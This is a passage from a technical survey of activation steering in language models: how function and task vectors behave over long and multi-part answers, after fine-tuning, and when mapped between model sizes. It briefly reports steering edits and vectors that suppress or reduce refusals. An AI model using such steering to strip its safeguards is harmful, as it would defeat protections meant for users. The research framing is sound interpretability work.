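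Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared the two approaches using vectors from in-context examples. They prompted Mistral 7B with either four examples that had the wanted property or four that lacked it, and averaged its activations for each kind of prompt at each step of the answer. At each step, they subtracted the "without" average from the "with" average. They then added these differences to the attention heads' outputs while the model answered a question with no examples in the prompt.

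In tests that steered the language of a model's answers, adding the vector only at the first step almost never changed the language. With Italian as the target, the model began its answer to "Name two types of desert biomes" with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering every step at normal strength gave a proper Italian answer, but at four times that strength the output was Italian nonsense. Reducing the strength steadily to zero over the answer kept the output in Italian and made it more fluent at high strengths.

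For other behaviours, the first token matters most. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a trained vector added at the last layer of a mathematics model at every step. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To", and inserting that word at the start instead reproduced much of the gain in accuracy. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the word worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbed later steps.

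Adding a vector repeatedly is not always more disruptive than adding it once. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum strength for Gemma at 50 both for the last prompt token alone and for all output tokens, but at only 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for all tokens. These vectors did not come from demonstrations, but the figures suggest that where one adds a vector can matter as much as how often.

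### Long answers

Adding a vector once can influence a long answer. Belitsky and colleagues made vectors from pairs of prompts with the same worked examples, where one prompt included the reasoning steps and the other gave only the final answers. They added these vectors once, at the end of the prompt and in every layer, to the stored keys and values that the model uses when it generates later tokens. Across four benchmarks, the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B grew from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy changed much less, rising from 83.1% to 85.6% on science questions and falling from 76.3% to 75.8% on school mathematics.

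This doesn't necessarily mean the vector was still affecting the output at token 200. In a small test of reasoning styles, every answer steered towards analogies began with "Just like". Once a model has written an opening such as "Step 1", that text makes it more likely to continue in the same way.

Xiong and colleagues' results help separate the effect of answer length from that of task difficulty. The table uses their accuracies to show what share of the benefit of eight demonstrations an ordinary task vector recovered.

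| Task | Answer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | One word | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Capitalise a list | 5 to 12 letters | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Reverse a list | 5 to 12 letters | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Worked solution | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Capitalising a list of letters and reversing it need answers of the same length, but the vectors recovered most of the benefit on capitalising and little on reversing, so length alone can't explain the failures. When capitalising, the model can take the letters in order, and each capital it writes shows what the task is. When reversing, it has to use the whole list to work out which letter comes next.

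The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. The experimenters stopped each answer at 512 tokens and looked for the words "The answer is". The demonstrations probably helped partly by showing the model how to write short solutions that end with this phrase. A vector could reproduce that part of the benefit without improving the model's reasoning.

Steering the generated tokens as well as the prompt improved accuracy considerably on some tasks. When Xiong and colleagues removed the task operator's corrections at output tokens in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86.2% to 77.3%, close to the 74.5% that the model scored with no intervention. Accuracy on translation fell by less than one point.

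They also moved the operator between tasks with long answers. In Qwen3-4B, an operator from school mathematics scored 51.2% on harder competition problems, the same as an operator made for those problems, and Qwen3-8B kept 0.72 of the gain. On multiple-choice science questions, the fractions of the gain retained were only 0.26 and slightly below zero. The form of the answer may again partly explain the difference, since both mathematics tasks end with a worked-out result and the science questions require a letter. These results are for an operator that acts at every layer and many positions, and a single vector might not carry over as well.

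### Answers with several parts

Li and colleagues tested tasks whose answers had up to five parts. Some tasks repeated one operation, such as giving three antonyms, or rearranged a list. Others combined different operations, as in the "ally, Apple" example. The researchers took each vector from demonstrations of the whole task and injected it once, at the colon.

Accuracy tended to fall from one part of the answer to the next. The test included only questions that the model answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations, so the model could produce the later parts when given examples. Accuracy held up well on some repeated and list tasks. On the mixed tasks, the vector generally helped the model produce only the first part.

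On the repeated tasks, the model may succeed partly by inferring the task from its own first answer. Once it begins its answer to "fall, everybody, intact" with "rise", the context contains one antonym pair. In a mixed task, by contrast, a first answer of "ally" doesn't indicate that the next should be a company. Supplying the correct first word without a vector would show how much the model can infer from its own answer, but the paper does not report such a control.

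A further experiment tested whether the missing instructions were at the commas. When the state from the initial colon was copied to a later comma, the model produced the right next part less than 1% of the time. With states from the matching commas in prompts with demonstrations, it did so 30% to 46% of the time in Gemma 3 and 20% to 29% in Qwen3. Anything after that next part was almost always wrong. The model seems to prepare much of each subtask only just before starting it, so repeating the first vector at every token would not supply the instructions for later subtasks. A user would need a different vector at each boundary, and even that recovered less than a vector does on a single task.

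These experiments test each vector only within the task it came from. The team found that the vectors for single antonyms and for lists of three words are similar but distinguishable, but did not try using one in place of the other.

### Long prompts and many turns

No one seems to have published a test of an extracted vector on a query that follows thousands of tokens of unrelated text. Xue and colleagues included irrelevant lists of colours and nations in their emotion prompts, but these added only a few words. Good results on short prompts don't show that a vector works on long ones, because the token that receives the vector has far more text to attend to in a long prompt.

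The nearest test is in *Don't Lose Focus* by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026). They made vectors by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's activations with and without an instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks. They then steered the model while it searched for a fact hidden in a long text. With one common method, compliance fell from 88.5% at about 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000. With another, it fell from 89.6% to 65.8%. The first method also reduced how often the model found the fact at 16,000 tokens, from 97.8% without steering to 72.6%.

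Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to attention moving from a few important tokens to the many unimportant ones. The first method changes what attention heads attend to, at every layer and in every head. An extracted vector added once to the residual stream could do less damage, or its effect could disappear sooner. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

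Tests with many turns of conversation also use vectors built in other ways, and their results differ. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a standard method, which adds a difference between averages, in a 20-turn conversation with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% at the start to 10% by the end, because the model got stuck repeating itself. The trained method in *DIAL* (2026) also weakened over ten turns, but training it with unrelated earlier turns in the prompt removed much of the decline.

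The effect of steering can also last longer than that of a prompt. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compared vectors for occupational roles with written role instructions over 30 turns. In the late turns on Qwen, steering alone did 14.6 percentage points better than the instructions, excluding replies that hit the length limit.

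## Does a vector survive fine-tuning of the model?

In the experiments so far, the model that received a vector had the same weights as the model that produced it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone who has stored vectors for one checkpoint has to decide whether to keep using them after an update or extract them again.

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, which gives a stored vector a reasonable chance. Suppose a later layer reads the residual stream through a matrix $W$. Its response to an injected vector $v$ then includes the term $Wv$. If fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, the term becomes

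$$(W + \Delta W)\,v = Wv + \Delta W\,v$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. The layer responds to the vector $v$ much as before as long as $\Delta W\,v$ is small compared with $Wv$. This is less likely to hold after a larger update, but the total size of the update is not enough to tell, because a large update may hardly affect the direction of $v$ and a small one may be concentrated on it.

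Sparse autoencoders provided some early support for this idea in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One trained on a middle layer of base Mistral-7B also worked on the chat version. When its reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations, the chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The result was similar for a Qwen 1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but the autoencoders did not transfer for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount.

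Even in the successful cases, the transferred autoencoders reconstructed a few extremely large activations badly. The main comparison left out these activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the very start of a text. The experiment also shows only that the two models use similar directions, not that adding one of those directions changes both models' behaviour in the same way.

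A stored vector requires less of the fine-tuned model than a newly extracted one. Both need the model's later layers to still act on the task representation, but a new vector also needs the model to still form that representation from demonstrations.

### From a language model to its vision-language version

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took task vectors from two language models and used them in versions later fine-tuned to accept images. They moved vectors from Vicuna to LLaVA-v1.5 and from Mistral to Idefics2.

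The vectors came from five written demonstrations, such as "Greece" paired with "Athens". The experimenters then gave the vision-language model a picture and overwrote one of its states with the vector, much as Hendel and colleagues did with text. Nothing else in the prompt specified the task. The six tasks included giving a country's capital, an animal's Latin name and the colour of a food. The table shows the average accuracy over the six tasks and the retained gains calculated from it.

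| Fine-tuned model | No vector | Its own vector | Vector from the language model | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | 32% | 37% | 1.16 |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 51% | 52% | 1.02 |

The vectors in the third column are a better baseline because they come from the same written demonstrations, run through the fine-tuned model. The older vectors did slightly better than these, but with 100 test questions per task, each average has a standard error of about two points, so the difference may be chance. Old and new vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs.

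The vectors were also more useful than the written examples themselves. With the five examples in the prompt, both vision-language models scored 18% on pictures, barely more than the 14% they would get by always giving the most common answer. Luo and colleagues found that the models often described the picture instead of doing the task.

These results are good evidence that a demonstration-derived vector can survive an update. But the update mainly added a new kind of input, and developers had little reason to change how the model names capitals or colours. A vector that overwrites the model's state may also survive fine-tuning better than one that is added to it, because it doesn't have to combine with a state that fine-tuning has altered.

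### What forgetting does to a vector

Fine-tuning a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tracked function vectors during this process in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on one task after another and tested them on general benchmarks along the way. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

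The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage.

| Prompt | Original model | After five sentiment tasks | After five summarisation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.9% | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| Five demonstrations | 58.9% | 24.2% | 37.9% |

Fine-tuning hurt the model's ability to use demonstrations much more than its ability to answer without them. A new vector taken from the fine-tuned model depends on that damaged ability, so it may work less well than one stored before fine-tuning. A retained gain above 1 could then occur because the denominator, the new vector's gain, is smaller, rather than because the old vector works better than before.

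After each task, Jiang and colleagues extracted a new function vector for each benchmark and compared it with the original model's. The similarity between the two vectors generally fell and recovered along with accuracy. For HellaSwag during the summarisation sequence, similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. That figure comes from only a handful of checkpoints, but plots with 40 points per benchmark show a similar relationship for three of the four benchmarks. The exception was counting objects, where the model showed no forgetting. The distance between the old and new weights was a much poorer guide to accuracy.

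A changed vector does not necessarily mean that the old one has stopped working. To separate the two, the paper writes the model's prediction as

$$P(y \mid D, x) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D, x)\, d\theta$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the task that the model infers. Fine-tuning can change how the model infers the task, which is the second factor, or how it carries out a given task, which is the first. Only a change in the first factor would harm a stored vector.

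The researchers tested this by adding the original model's vector to the later checkpoints. HellaSwag scores rose by an average of 7.3 points in one set of results. They conclude that the old skill is still present but new ones overshadow it. The group's earlier paper, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), had drawn the same conclusion from Llama-2-7B-chat alone. After six rounds of fine-tuning, the model had lost about ten points on questions with instructions, such as choosing the capital of Japan from a numbered list, but had gained about two when it only had to judge how a plain statement like "The capital city of Japan is" should continue.

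This is encouraging for anyone with a stored vector, but it doesn't measure portability precisely. The 7.3 points come from the best of five layers, and there is no fresh vector from the later checkpoint to compare with, so one can't calculate how much of a fresh vector's gain the stored one retains. The model also did fairly well on HellaSwag without a vector, so the prompt must already have made the task reasonably clear.

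Another experiment in the paper suggests a different explanation for the benefit. Instead of adding the old vector, the researchers subtracted the vector for the newly learned task. In one case, this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. Adding the old vector might therefore help partly by weakening the newly learned behavior. Adding a vector for an unrelated old task would test this. The paper does report that random vectors had a negligible effect, but only in the original model.

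The list of influential attention heads changed slowly while Llama-2-7B-chat learned the summarisation tasks, so the experimenters kept the same ten heads throughout and measured only their outputs again. This suggests that doing the same after a model update would take less compute than repeating the whole procedure, since ranking the heads is the most compute-intensive step.

People who control the fine-tuning can also try to hold the vectors in place. Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the chosen heads on the training examples:

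$$\ell_{FV} = \sum_{(l,k) \in \mathcal{S}} \big\lVert h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x) - h^{\text{new}}_{lk}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of ten heads, and $h_{lk}(x)$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ at the last token. This penalty and a second one kept the function vectors for the general benchmarks much closer to the originals, even though the training used no data from those benchmarks. In Llama-2-7B-chat, average accuracy with demonstrations was 17.5 points higher with the penalties than without them. The paper does not test whether stored vectors also work better after such training.

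These seem to be the only published tests that take a vector from demonstrations in one checkpoint and use it in a later one, though researchers have also reused trained vectors within model families. Neither test covers storing an antonym or translation vector from a base model and adding it to the post-trained version on zero-shot text prompts, which is perhaps the most common case.

### From a post-trained model back to its base

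Davidson and colleagues moved vectors in the opposite direction, taking them from post-trained models and adding them to their base models. They made these vectors from written instructions and did not move any demonstration vectors between checkpoints.

The vectors worked well in the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Zero-shot accuracy was close to that of the post-trained models with the same vectors. The gain was probably a little smaller, because the base models score higher without a vector. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answers 12.8% of zero-shot prompts correctly without one, and the post-trained version answers 7.7%.

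The imported vectors also tended to steer base models better than the base models' own instruction vectors did, so their retained gain, as usually defined, would be above 1. Much of this is because base models tend to produce poor instruction vectors, which makes the denominator small. Even so, the base models' later layers could evidently use a good instruction vector when given one. In these models, post-training seems mainly to have improved how the model turns an instruction into a representation of the task.

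In the two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the imported vectors had little effect or did slight harm. The failure is clearer in the 3-billion-parameter model, because instruction vectors made in the base model itself do work there. Davidson and colleagues describe both models as distilled, meaning trained partly to imitate larger models, but do not test whether this explains the failure. A user could not have predicted the failure just from knowing that the two checkpoints were closely related.

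The team also tested which stage of post-training makes good instruction vectors possible, using four released versions of OLMo 2 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one after preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and one after reinforcement learning. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions.

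Each vector in this comparison was made and tested in the same version of the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vector survives any of the three stages. It does help with deciding which vectors to store, because an instruction vector from the base model would be weak even in that model, while a demonstration vector would at least start out effective.

The base model can follow the instructions even though its instruction vectors are weak. With the five best instructions for each task in the prompt, the base version of OLMo answered 82.4% of questions correctly and the final version 83.6%. Post-training changed the vectors much more than the behaviour they are meant to reproduce. In the Llama models, the heads specific to instructions were in earlier layers after post-training, about level with the demonstration heads. The number of heads shared by the two kinds of vector stayed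 the same, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that post-training leaves the demonstration heads mostly unchanged. If so, demonstration vectors may survive post-training better than instruction vectors, but the evidence is indirect.

### A direction that only the later model acts on

A steering vector that transfers one way between a base model and its fine-tuned version may not transfer the other way. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach. It compared base Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length.

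1. They had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems and used another model to mark where it backtracked.
2. They ran these same texts through both models and saved the activations at layer 10.
3. For each model, they took the average activation from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average.
4. They added each of the two resulting vectors to each of the two models and measured how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

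The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, although the two vectors' cosine similarity was only about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model already had the direction, but only the reasoning model had learned to respond to it. Davidson and colleagues found the reverse, with base models better able to act on a vector than to produce it.

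The base model's vector worked better than several alternatives, including random noise and vectors for other parts of the reasoning, such as setting up the problem. Noise did make the model write "wait" more often, however. The vector did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more general than a habit of writing them.

The result is limited evidence about stored vectors. The vector came from the base model's activations on texts from the reasoning model, so no one could have made it before the fine-tuning. The study also covers only one pair of models, and it used a contrast between points in a text rather than demonstrations of a task.

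### Steering that is already in the weights

Another way to preserve steering through an update is to write it into the weights beforehand. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with a direction for brief answers, which they found by comparing prompts that ask for short answers with prompts that ask for long ones. If $d$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

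$$W' = W + a\,dd^{\top}W$$

where $a$ sets the strength. The edit amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along $d$. It therefore can't introduce a behaviour that the model lacks, as adding a vector sometimes can.

Researchers edited five post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all of their weights on a general set of questions and answers. They measured the average length, in tokens, of the models' answers to prompts that asked for a very brief summary.

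| Model | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Share of the shortening kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

After fine-tuning, the models kept 73% of the effect on average, but none was close to that figure. The three Llama models kept all of it or more, while SOLAR lost it completely. Qwen's share is low partly because its original answers were short, so the edit removed only about 14 tokens, and fine-tuning put ten of them back.

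Some of this variation may be unrelated to the edit, because fine-tuning can itself make answers longer or shorter. The paper does not report the length of brief answers from unedited models after the same training. It does include such a control in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after that training, which Glass and colleagues count as full preservation. But the training also shortened the answers of unedited models, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. The edit therefore accounted for a difference of 36.5 tokens after training, compared with 47.1 before, so a fairer estimate of the share kept is 0.77.

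Across all the models and training runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where the behaviour had returned to normal. Glass and colleagues infer that the models learned to work around the edit, but do not identify how. A direction that is unchanged in the new weights may therefore no longer have the same effect.

The training data also made a difference. The study's other edit, which suppressed refusals, kept on average only 0.31 of its effect after fine-tuning on data in which about 0.1% of the examples directly opposed it. A vector stored outside the model might do better under the same conditions. The model can learn to compensate for an edit that is in its weights throughout training, but nothing in training would push it to compensate for a vector that is absent. The stored vector could still fail if fine-tuning changed the layers that respond to it. Adding the original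 brevity vector to the fine-tuned SOLAR model would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not reapply any direction after training.

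## Can a vector be moved to a model of a different size?

A steering vector from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, and the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so the vector can't be added to it. Matching lengths are not enough, though. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual streams both have 4,096 entries. When steering vectors from each model were added directly to the other, the probability of the intended answer to two-choice questions was between 44% and 57%, close to chance, in 13 of 14 cases. On questions about accepting correction from humans, Llama 3.1's probability of the intended answer was 82% with no vector, 48% with Llama 2's vector and 90% with its own.

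Like Todd and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues extracted new vectors for each model they tested, in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. This shows that the method scales, but it doesn't show that a vector from one model can be moved to a model of a different size.

### Translating between two residual streams

The usual way to move a vector is to fit an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant offset. The researcher runs the same texts through models A and B, saves a pair of activations for each text or token, and finds the $M$ and $b$ that best satisfy

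$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b$$

in the least-squares sense. For the two Gemma models, $M$ has about 8.3 million entries. For GPT-J and its rotated copy, the fit would simply recover the rotation $R$.

A steering vector needs only $M$. If the vector is a difference between two states, $v = h_1 - h_0$, the offset cancels:

$$(M h_1 + b) - (M h_0 + b) = M v$$

The same holds for any vector added to the residual stream, including a function vector, because adding $v$ in model A changes the translated state by $Mv$. Translating a task vector that overwrites the state also requires the offset, because such a vector is a complete state rather than a change to one.

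As a small example, suppose model A has two coordinates, model B has three, and the fitted map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Model A's state is $(3, 2)$ with demonstrations and $(1, 1)$ without, so the steering vector is $(2, 1)$. The two states translate to $(8, 4, 4)$ and $(6, 2, 1)$, which differ by $(2, 2, 3)$. Multiplying $(2, 1)$ by $M$ gives the same vector. Adding the offset as well would give $(7, 2, 2)$, which points in a noticeably different direction (cosine similarity 0.77).

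The example also shows a limit of moving a vector to a larger model. In every vector this map produces, the third entry equals the first plus half the second. No vector from model A can therefore become $(0, 0, 1)$, even if that is the direction model B uses for the task. Likewise, a linear map from Gemma-2-2B can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. A linear map from a larger model to a smaller one must instead send some directions to zero.

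### Steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of text. They made most of their vectors by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. A vector that reduced refusals, mapped in either direction, worked about as well as the receiving model's own, but each point in that comparison is based on only 15 responses.

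The team also used 13 sets of two-choice questions about attitudes and behaviour. For each set, they compared how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer under the mapped vector and under its own vector. The mean correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations can't show how much of the steering effect the mapping preserved, because both sets of preferences come from the same model answering the same questions. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1, and it would probably also be high for a weak random vector.

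The paper's formula also adds the offset to the mapped vector, so every vector gets the same extra component. The refusal result suggests that this did little harm in that case.

Some of the directions in the study came from a sparse autoencoder instead, including ones for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. Steering worked better with a map from the autoencoder's feature values to the 9B model's activations than with a map from one model's residual stream to the other's.

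Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used the same two Gemma models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* but left out the offset. Each vector was the difference between average activations on English text and on its translation into another European language. The mapped vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, so an average over languages would be a poor guide to how well any particular vector works.

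They also tested the map on whole states by running text through the lower layers of the 2B model, translating the result, and feeding it into the upper layers of the 9B model. The prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone. The combination was worse than either model, even though the same map transferred some steering vectors well.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) made the largest jump in size, moving a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a reasoning model less likely to stop and recheck its work. On 400 mathematics questions, it shortened the larger models' output by 30% to 35%, while random directions moved with the same maps made the output longer. The direction also lowered accuracy on competition problems, by 7.0 points in the original model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in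 the larger ones.

Vitenko chose the strength separately for each model, using development questions with known answers. The main direction came from a tool trained only on the 1.7B model, so the larger models had no equivalent of their own to compare it with. That comparison exists for a simpler direction, the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before paragraphs that begin with "Wait". In the 8B model, the mapped version saved 22.0% of tokens and the model's own version saved 26.7%, a retained gain of 0.82.

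### What the map has already seen

Huang and colleagues reported even better transfer for eleven concepts, such as sycophancy, fairness and happiness. Most of their tests were between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families. On two-choice questions, mapped vectors did almost exactly as well as the target model's own vectors. On questions about accepting correction, Llama 2 scored 63.8% with no vector, 91.2% with its own, and 91.4% with a vector mapped from either of the other two models.

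The way they fitted the map makes this result nearly inevitable. In the main experiment, they used the same contrasting texts that had produced the vector. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ contain the two models' activations on those texts, one text per row, and let $c$ be the weights that turn the rows into a difference between averages. Model A's vector is then $c^{\top}X_A$, and model B's own vector is $c^{\top}X_B$. No concept had more than about 1,000 pairs of texts, while the activations of these models have at least 3,584 entries. With fewer texts than entries, least squares can generally fit the data exactly, so that $X_A M^{\top} = X_B$ and

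$$c^{\top}X_A M^{\top} = c^{\top}X_B$$

The "moved" vector is then just model B's own vector, computed indirectly. This would be true even if the two models represented the concept in unrelated ways.

Their test across sizes, from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B, has a similar problem. The data set for the vector, which represented a safety-related concept, had 128 items, while the small model's activations have 896 entries, so the mapping between the models could fit the data exactly. The vector was the main direction of the differences rather than their average, but after an exact fit the transferred vector would still be a weighted sum of the 7B model's own differences. That may be why it steered the 7B model more strongly than the original steered the 0.5B model.

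In a second, more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts for one concept and used it to move the vector for another. The moved vectors raised the probability of the intended choice in 38 of 42 cases and the scores of open-ended answers in 26 of 42. When vectors for accepting correction were moved to Llama 2, the one from Llama 3.1 retained 74% of the gain and the one from Qwen2 only 36%.

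Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama 8B, Qwen 9B and Gemma 12B on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, fully separate from the texts used to make the vectors. They then moved vectors for truthfulness (true answers minus false ones) and sentiment (positive reviews minus negative ones). To compare these fairly with the target model's own vectors, they set the strengths so that both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

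The retained gain ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 across the 12 combinations of models and concept. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.79 for a third vector, which makes a model more likely to say it doesn't know. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

That drop matters for extracted vectors, because none of the vectors in these five studies came from task demonstrations. A prompt made of word pairs and arrows differs more from ordinary prose than a film or restaurant review does, so a map fitted on Wikipedia sentences could be even worse at translating the state at the final arrow. Fitting the map on few-shot prompts for other tasks might help.

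### Going through the vocabulary

In the closest test that does use demonstrations, Kwon and colleagues moved task information between model sizes without mapping one residual stream onto another. Their Linear Task Vector normally uses a matrix to predict how demonstrations would change a model's final state. For the transfer, they replaced the larger model's final states with its output scores. Two models that share a tokenizer score the same list of tokens, so the entry for "positive" is in the same place in both.

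For a set of queries $x_j$, they fit a matrix $\tilde W$ by ridge regression:

$$\min_{\tilde W}\; \sum_{j=1}^{256} \big\lVert z^{L}_{\text{demo}}(x_j) - z^{S}_{0}(x_j) - \tilde W h^{S}_{0}(x_j) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \tilde W \rVert^2$$

Here $z^{L}_{\text{demo}}$ denotes the larger model's scores with demonstrations in the prompt, and $z^{S}_{0}$ and $h^{S}_{0}$ denote the smaller model's scores and final state without demonstrations. For a new query $x$, the corrected scores are $z^{S}_{0}(x) + \tilde W h^{S}_{0}(x)$. The 256 queries need no labels, although the demonstrations do.

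The experiment moved information from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen2.5-7B on eight classification tasks, most with ten demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the tasks and the average across all eight.

| Task | 7B, no demonstrations | 7B, own correction | 7B, correction from 72B | 7B, real demonstrations | 72B, real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 56.8 | 66.5 | 90.2 | 76.0 | 95.8 |
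| Topic (14 categories) | 73.2 | 77.2 | 92.7 | 83.5 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment (5 levels) | 20.0 | 33.2 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| Type of question | 67.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 75.4 |
| Average of eight tasks | 58.8 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 84.3 |

On average, the correction from the 72B model worked better than the 7B model's own, with a retained gain of 1.43, and came within a point of real demonstrations. On question types, the retained gain was only 0.23. The 72B model does worse than the 7B model on this task when given demonstrations, so the correction made the 7B model imitate a weaker model.

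Imitation is a fair description of the method in general. The smaller model computes its scores by multiplying its final state by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, so the corrected scores are

$$W_{\text{out}}h^{S}_{0}(x) + \tilde W h^{S}_{0}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} + \tilde W)\,h^{S}_{0}(x)$$

This is the same as giving the smaller model a new output matrix for the task, fitted to the larger model's answers. It resembles distillation more than moving an internal state. Fitting the same matrix to the correct labels of the 256 queries would show how much the larger model contributes beyond supplying good answers.

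The correction also depends on the query, unlike a fixed vector. Kwon and colleagues tested a fixed vector within Llama-3.1-8B by adding the average change due to demonstrations to every query's final state. Average accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 75.2% for the matrix and 63.5% for no intervention. But a fixed vector at the final layer can only shift each label's score by the same amount for every query, because no layers remain to combine it with the input. The result is therefore weak evidence about fixed vectors added in the middle of a model.

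### Mapping a vector or extracting a new one

Fitting a map requires running the target model on many texts and saving its activations. Anyone who can do that can also run the demonstrations through the target model and extract a new vector.

For a few tasks, extracting vectors is usually faster than training a map. Bello and colleagues needed an average of 200 minutes on a single-chip node to train each map. Kwon and colleagues took 28 seconds to extract a task vector from Llama-3.1-8B and 199 seconds to extract a function vector. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ, but 200 minutes is enough time to extract about 430 task vectors or 60 function vectors.

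A map becomes more worthwhile with use, because one map can carry any number of vectors. If it costs $C$ to fit, and extracting a vector costs $c_A$ in the source model and $c_B$ in the target, then moving $n$ vectors is cheaper than extracting them again when

$$C + n\,c_A < n\,c_B$$

If the source vectors already exist, $c_A$ is zero and the figures above give the break-even points. If they don't, mapping from a large model to a small one never saves compute, because extraction takes more compute in the large model. The comparison also assumes that a moved vector is as good as a new one, but in the cleanest tests, retained gains were mostly below 1.

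Mapping makes more sense when the vector took a lot of computation to make. Vitenko's direction relied on two helper models trained on about 900,000 text positions, and repeating that training for a model with 235 billion parameters would be computationally demanding. Mapping could also help when the target model learns poorly from demonstrations or has too short a context window to hold them. Kwon and colleagues designed their method for such cases, but its matrix is specific to one task, so each new task requires running the 72B model on another 256 queries with demonstrations. After that, the 7B model can work alone.

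## Do vectors trained on a fixed objective carry over better?

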